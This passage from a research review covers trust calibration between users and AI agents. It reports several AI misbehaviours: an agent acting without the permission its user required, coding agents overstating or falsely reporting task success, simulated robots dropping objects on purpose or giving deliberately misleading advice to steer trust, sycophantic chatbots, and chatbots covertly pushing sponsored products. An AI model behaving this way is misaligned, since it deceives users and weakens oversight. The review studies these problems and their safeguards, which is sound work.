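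The robot findings carry over less well to how developers respond to risk. Developers were somewhat more careful with sensitive files than with internet access and outside tools. 21% often let agents read sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let them use the internet and outside tools that way. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more unchecked approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

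Developers who knew of failures weren't more cautious either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. In the robot models, a failure lowers trust. Perhaps failures have this effect only when people see them for themselves.

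Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2%. This result supports the view that the robot findings carry over, because a fixed rule for each activity would miss most of the explained variation and adapting to the individual might help. However, neither factor explained the remaining 70%, and people may grant autonomy out of convenience as much as trust.

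These findings are all self-reported by developers, and some unchecked approvals are sensible, such as for a familiar, harmless command. More than half (57%) also said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, whereas the developers interviewed a year earlier rarely watched. The samples differ, and longer tasks may have given the later group more reason to watch. That group may also have overstated how much they watch.

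### Actions that nobody approved

More developers stepped in because the agent was doing the wrong thing than because it was doing something dangerous. In the survey, 65% intervened when it misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

The robot and its partner always had the same goal, which was to clear the table. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, its user must judge both whether the result is right and whether the agent should have acted at all.

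*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that start useful work unasked, shows how much an unauthorised action can matter. In one scenario, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports it afterwards. The session is useful and doesn't clash with anything.

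Thirty students and professionals read week-long logs like this one and rated their trust at three points on a five-point scale. When an agent that had respected the user's wishes went ahead without permission, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points, even though the outcome was correct. When an agent that had overstepped began asking again, trust rose by 1.27 points. When the agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as appropriate (4.71).

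Chen and colleagues' model would have counted the unapproved session as a success and raised its trust estimate. A model for agents would need to record whether the agent had permission as well as whether the action worked. But the slow recovery of trust is familiar from studies of automation and fits the idea that a failure does the most damage when trust is high.

These participants judged a story about someone else's calendar, and the story drew attention to the broken instruction. A busy user might not notice an extra 15-minute session, or might welcome it. The size of the drop is therefore less certain than its direction.

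The user's sense of control may explain part of the reaction. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* reports one experiment on this.

The 2025 experiment compared agents that always asked before sending a message, agents that asked only when they detected sensitive information, and agents that never asked. An agent's autonomy changed how personalisation affected users, mainly through how much control they felt they had.

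### When the agent reports its own results

A developer who neither watches the work nor checks it closely depends on the agent's final report. The robot's partner doesn't need a report because they can see whether the glass broke. The agent's report comes from the same system that did the work, so one misunderstanding can make both wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent completes 80% of its tasks and reports success on all of those and on half of its failures. Out of 100 tasks, its user reads 90 reports of success, of which 80 are true. A report of success therefore raises the probability that the task succeeded from 80% to only 89%, whereas someone who sees an intact glass on the robot's tray knows that the task succeeded. A user who believes every report will think the agent succeeds 90% of the time. This is the earlier problem of unnoticed errors, except that here the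 agent's false reports hide them.

Yang and colleagues found unsupported or false claims in 37% of agents' work reports. They also examined 339 such claims that agents admitted making after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real work. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, and reported that it was done. But it had sent the changes to the wrong place, so the update the user had asked for never arrived.

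People often rely on passing tests instead of checking the work. Some of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews reviewed test results instead of code, and one argued that good enough tests would make reading the code unnecessary. In the case above, the tests didn't help because they didn't cover delivery.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. In the cases Yang and colleagues studied, users had to send a median of three more messages to sort out a false claim, and some claims took far more. Users who had been through this several times would have good reason to trust agents less, but they could respond only to the false claims they caught.

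The agent sees just as little of its user's reaction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, could count only the failures that developers visibly corrected. The log doesn't show when a developer quietly fixes a small error in the editor, so a trust-adaptive agent that relied on it would take the lack of a visible correction as a sign of satisfaction.

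The robot models also have only one person and one robot, so they offer no way to divide blame or credit when work passes through several agents. Pranav V and colleagues describe a developer who approves a software design written by one agent and never rereads it, while a second agent writes code from the design and a third tests the code. The developer still relies on the first agent, because the later work is built on its design.

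### Which robot findings have a counterpart

Just as some robots start with low-risk objects, an agent could start with steps that are easy to undo and leave the dangerous ones until its user trusts it. Automatic approval becomes more common as users gain experience, which suggests that trust in agents can build up in this way.

However, the method worked at the table because the robot never dropped anything. In a similar sequence, Anthropic's testers saw a run of harmless prompts followed by a dangerous one, and those who had seen the most harmless prompts were the least likely to stop the dangerous one. If an agent sometimes makes serious mistakes, building trust on easy steps could weaken supervision just before it is needed. Success with easy steps is also poor evidence about hard ones, since an agent that reads a hundred files correctly may still delete the wrong accounts.

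Asking for help carries over better to AI agents. Mangalindan and colleagues' robot asked its supervisor to steer only when an object was difficult to handle and trust seemed low. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stops itself more often than users interrupt it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to check in when instructions were ambiguous. But these are responses to risk and uncertainty, and an agent can make them without estimating trust. Anthropic's count also doesn't show whether Claude Code asks at the right moments.

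Zahedi and colleagues' robot earned trust by taking the route its supervisor expected. The equivalent for an agent is keeping to the agreed plan and asking before departing from it. The reasons developers gave for intervening, and the fall in trust when the calendar agent acted without permission, suggest that this matters at least as much with agents as with robots.

The rule that people step in less as they trust more does not carry over to AI agents in its simple form. It may still hold for prompts, which people turn off or stop reading as they gain experience, but not for interruptions. A usable model would have to represent prompts and interruptions separately and include whether the prompts were on.

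None of these studies tested a trust-adaptive agent with real users, and no such trial appears to have been published. The experiment on personalisation assigned each level of autonomy at random instead of matching it to the user's trust. Oh and colleagues come closest, with a proposal that an agent should estimate trust from the user's profile, history and feedback, and use that estimate to decide whether to prepare work quietly, suggest it or carry it out.

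So far, researchers have tested existing agents only on simulated users. The best model went exactly as far as the simulated user wanted in 52% of cases. Language models acting as judges nevertheless rated that agent's competence and understandability above 4.5 out of 5. Judges like these could make it even harder to estimate trust, because they were fairly tolerant of the behaviour that made human readers lose trust.

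If the number of prompts is what wears people down, showing more approval prompts to a user who trusts too much would make each one less effective, so a trial might do better to show fewer. Suppose a session has 60 prompts and the last one is for a dangerous action. At the rates Anthropic reported, about 5% of people would stop it. If the agent asked only about its ten riskiest actions, the same prompt would come early enough for about 17% to stop it. This change wouldn't require any estimate of trust, though most people would still approve the action.

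Other safeguards depend less on the user's attention. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with a record of what the agent did. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Nobody has tested whether such alarms improve developers' decisions.

The detector would not have caught the mistake at the coffee company, because the report was accurate by the agent's own definition. A reversible first step, such as suspending the 4,300 accounts for two months before deleting them, might have caught it, because the subscribers would have complained while the developer could still restore everything.

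## Whether the system and its user want the same thing

The coffee company's agent deleted the wrong accounts by mistake, and nobody gained from it, but a system can also work towards a goal its user doesn't share. Researchers who build trust-adaptive robots have mostly assumed that their robots don't do this. Chen and colleagues state that a person and a robot working together share one measure of success. They therefore assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them on purpose, and that trust will depend mainly on how capable the robot seems.

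The model uses a single set of scores to represent what both partners want, so any plan that raises the expected total counts as good for the person. It can't represent someone who thinks the robot can move the glass but suspects its motives. It also doesn't distinguish between a bottle that slips and one that the robot drops deliberately.

### A robot that fails on purpose

That second omission matters once a robot can gain from failing. Chen and colleagues calculated what their robot should do if it dropped the glass nine times in ten. Leaving the glass to the robot would then lose the team 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), while the team would lose nothing if the person took over. As long as the robot could only try its best, the planner had it reach for the glass first, when the person was most likely to step in.

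The researchers then gave the robot the option of failing deliberately with any object, and cut the score for clearing a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The new plan began with the can, to test the person's trust. If the person took over, the robot inferred that trust was already low and had no need to reduce it. If the person let the robot clear the can, it inferred that trust was high and dropped the bottles on purpose before reaching for the glass.

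The lower score for bottles makes dropping them worthwhile. Dropping all three loses 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass (0.9 ÷ 7.8). At the original score, dropping them would lose 3 points and require an increase of about 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, the plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues did not test the plan on people. Someone who realised that the robot was dropping bottles on purpose might stop trusting it with anything, including the jobs it does well. The researchers also point out that their robot arm can't talk. A language-model assistant can tell its user that it is unreliable at a certain kind of question, instead of failing on purpose.

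### A robot that recommends the opposite

A robot can also benefit from deceiving its user when trust is too low. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear at each one. The simulated person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. When they reject it, they either use their own judgement or do the opposite of what the robot advised.

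Suppose trust is 0.3, the person does the opposite of any advice they reject, and the robot is trying to get them to wear the gear. They wear it 30% of the time if the robot recommends it and 70% of the time if it advises against it. A planner that maximises only the mission score will therefore give misleading advice whenever trust is below about 0.5. The person then finds out that the advice was wrong, trust falls further, and misleading advice works even better at the next site. If people instead fall back on their own judgement when they reject advice, the planner has no reason to do this, because wrong advice can only mislead those who still follow it.

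The proposed remedy gives the robot a bonus for gaining trust whenever its recommendation proves right. At site *k* the bonus is weighted at 80/(1 + e^(0.5*k*)), or about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last. For comparison, the team loses 110 points for meeting a threat without the gear and 50 for wearing it when there is no threat. The bonus stops most of the manipulation, but not at the last site, where it is almost zero.

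The table shows average results for a robot that has an accurate scanner and assumes people do the opposite of advice they reject. Mission scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | What people do when they reject advice | Score without bonus | Score with bonus | Final trust without bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 | −801 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
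| 0.67 | Use their own judgement | −716 | −698 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 | −833 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 0.33 | Use their own judgement | −809 | −763 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The bonus does almost no harm when people start with high trust. When they start with low trust and do the opposite of what the robot recommends, it lowers the result by 65 points, because the robot gives up a trick that works. The bonus helps when the robot has misjudged them. The simulation had no human participants, so it can't show how often people react to a robot by doing the opposite.

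The remedy also depends on the user finding out whether each site contained a threat, so that the robot can gain trust only by being right. In a conversation where users don't find out whether the assistant was right, a bonus for gaining trust would reward anything that made them trust it more.

### Adapting to what the user prefers

A robot's criteria for success may also differ from those of the person it works with. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) used a similar search mission, in which sending an armoured robot ahead protects a soldier's health but takes time. Twelve engineering students each completed three missions of 40 sites. In one mission, the system inferred from the student's choices how much they valued health over saving time, and based its recommendations on that. In the other two, it used its own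 fixed priorities. Students trusted the adapting system most and followed its recommendations most often.

More agreement doesn't necessarily mean a better result, though. In the researchers' model, a person follows a recommendation with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*, where *t* is their trust and *q* is the chance they would choose that action anyway. If trust is 0.5, people follow a recommendation 95% of the time when *q* is 90%, and 55% of the time when *q* is 10%. A system could thus raise agreement by 40 percentage points just by recommending what people would probably do anyway. The paper's conclusion mentions improved performance, but the reported results cover only trust and agreement.

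A larger follow-up, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), did measure performance, weighting the health and time left at the end by each participant's stated preference. In one of its two experiments, 24 students worked with a system that began with no information about people's preferences. Adapting raised agreement from 28 to 36 of 40 sites and average trust from 0.42 to 0.65, but performance rose only from 46 to 52, a difference that could be due to chance.

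In the other experiment, the system began with a good estimate of typical preferences, drawn from earlier participants. For these 30 students, adapting made no significant difference to trust or performance. The best average score in either experiment, 61, came from the version that did not try to learn about the individual. The two experiments had different participants, so this is only suggestive, but the earlier robot trials included no such comparison with a good general rule.

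It is at least defensible for a robot to adapt to how much risk its user will accept for speed, because that is the user's choice. Whether a site contains a gunman is a question of fact. Someone who asks a chatbot about leaving their job will state preferences and beliefs in the same message, and an assistant that adapts to both may confirm false beliefs.

### Assistants that agree too much

Researchers call a language model sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them even when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Afterwards, people whose chatbot took their side were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the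 relationship. They also trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more and were more inclined to use it again.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Part of the gap in trust may reflect dislike of a harsh critic. Since nobody knew who had been right in these conflicts, the experiment also can't show that people's judgement got worse. A companion experiment with 804 people gives better evidence of this, because it used written scenarios in which online readers had agreed that the narrator was at fault. Participants who imagined themselves as the narrator were still more likely to feel they were in the right after reading a flattering reply.

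*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of one model: an ordinary one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be agreeable to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most agreeable one 9%. But among 200 people who discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with the model, trust averaged 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the ordinary one.

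Making the ordinary version more agreeable didn't raise trust further, perhaps because it was already quite sycophantic. The accuracy scores and the trust ratings come from different tasks, and the instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed. So the study shows only that a more reliable assistant can earn less trust, not that people prefer wrong answers.

Flattery can also lower trust. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that agreeing with users raised their trust when the model's tone was neutral, but lowered it when the model also complimented them, because the agreement then seemed less authentic. Flattery may therefore work best when people don't notice it.

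A system and its user often have different goals, even when the user can check the results. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The novices did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The programs displayed accuracy scores, which gave the novices feedback on the task but much less feedback on the advice, since a poor score could equally mean that the program was hard to fix.

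### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers usually train assistants partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers with a high predicted rating, or reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training makes an assistant more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs.

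In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user gets *d* points more reward than every answer that corrects them. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(*βd*), where *β* is the strength of the training. If a model initially agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time and *d* is 1, training with *β* = 1 raises that to 40%, and training with *β* = 2 raises it to 65%. If corrections got the extra point instead, training with *β* = 1 would lower agreement to 8%. Training on preferences therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward favours, which isn't always flattery.

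Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the first answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

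Training could lead users to trust an assistant more than its accuracy justifies. If raters approve of agreement, the assistant learns to agree, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that its users will trust it more for doing so. Bo and colleagues recount an example from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

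None of this requires an estimate of the user's trust. If an assistant had such an estimate and its training rewarded trust, it could flatter only the users who were starting to doubt it.

### Raising trust for the owner's benefit

A system that can lower trust when it is too high can also raise it when that suits the system's owner. Replacing the team's score with the seller's profit would be enough to make Chen and colleagues' planner work for a seller. Where the robot cleared the bottles first to build trust, the seller's system would make several good, cheap recommendations before an expensive one.

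Chatbots can already steer purchases without estimating trust. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. Of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one. Of those who used a chatbot told to promote sponsored books, 61% did. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, the figure fell to 41%, but only 15% of people noticed any bias.

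The harm in this case was small. The sponsored books were no worse than the others. People were about as likely to keep their book rather than swap it for a dollar whether or not the chatbot had promoted it. After the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. The same methods could do more damage if a company used them to promote worse products or financial advice that served its own interests.

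### Disclosure

Telling users what the system is doing, as supporters of adaptation may recommend, did not significantly reduce the share who chose sponsored books when Salvi and colleagues tested it. They warned one group in advance and labelled the sponsored books, and 56% of that group still chose one, compared with 61% of people who saw no labels.

Labels seem to do no better on personal questions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a permanent banner warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The data are still compatible with a small benefit,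 a drop of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

This is especially awkward for a trust-adaptive assistant. After the warning, its estimate of the user's trust would fall, suggesting that the user was better protected, even though the assistant still had about as much influence as before. If trust fell far enough, the assistant might even respond with a supporting explanation.

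A label on a book at least shows people which recommendation to doubt. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that people can't discount framing they don't perceive. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they wronged a friend also has no correct answer to compare its reply with, so they can't tell how much of its sympathy to discount. These results give little support to the transfer view, which relies on disclosure to prevent deceptive adaptation.

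### Limits on what the system may do

A developer could also restrict the interventions, allowing an assistant to respond to high trust with sources, pauses or reasons for doubt, but forbidding deliberate errors, false confidence and advice that it expects the user to reject. Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that such limits can work, because the planner used deliberate failure only after the researchers added it to the robot's options.

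This fits the safeguards view because it protects users regardless of the system's goal. It also needs no ground truth for some interventions, since an auditor can check whether an assistant paused or showed a source without knowing whether its answer was right.

Limits are harder to enforce in conversation than in a tabletop task, because almost any sentence can raise or lower trust. Even permitted interventions can serve the owner. For instance, a shopping assistant could give reasons for doubt only about rival products. An auditor would have to compare many conversations to find this pattern. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs, which the company usually controls.

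### Rewarding the user's accuracy

A developer could also reward the system when its user decides correctly, and give it nothing for trust itself. This would remove the direct incentive to flatter, but it wouldn't rule out deception. Chen and colleagues' robot dropped bottles on purpose while maximising a score it shared with its partner. Developers would therefore also need to limit the system's interventions.

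Naveed and Fain's four versions all scored between 53% and 54% on knowledge questions that no user was disputing. A developer who tested accuracy only with those questions would have missed the gap between 82% and 9% that appeared under pressure.

Checking each statement for accuracy isn't enough either. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An ordinary GPT model gave some of them valid examples that suited their current guess, and they became more confident. People who received randomly chosen valid examples instead found the rule nearly five times as often. The model misled people through its choice of true examples, so the reward would have to depend on what the user concluded.

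The developer can't calculate that reward where no ground truth exists. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, but applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false. Cheng and colleagues used online readers' verdicts as a substitute for ground truth in their written scenarios. A system trained on such verdicts would learn what those readers approve of instead of what the user approves of.

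Developers can still test for consistency. Naveed and Fain gave each version of their model 1,591 pairs of accounts, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. The most agreeable version told both sides that they were not at fault in 63% of pairs, compared with 25% for the ordinary version and 19% for the accuracy-first one. The ideal figure isn't zero, because sometimes neither side is to blame. But every version judged the same conflicts, so the most agreeable version's higher rate must come from its instruction to agree. A test like this can limit flattery without anyone deciding who was right, but it gives a trust-adaptive assistant no standard for how much its user should trust it.
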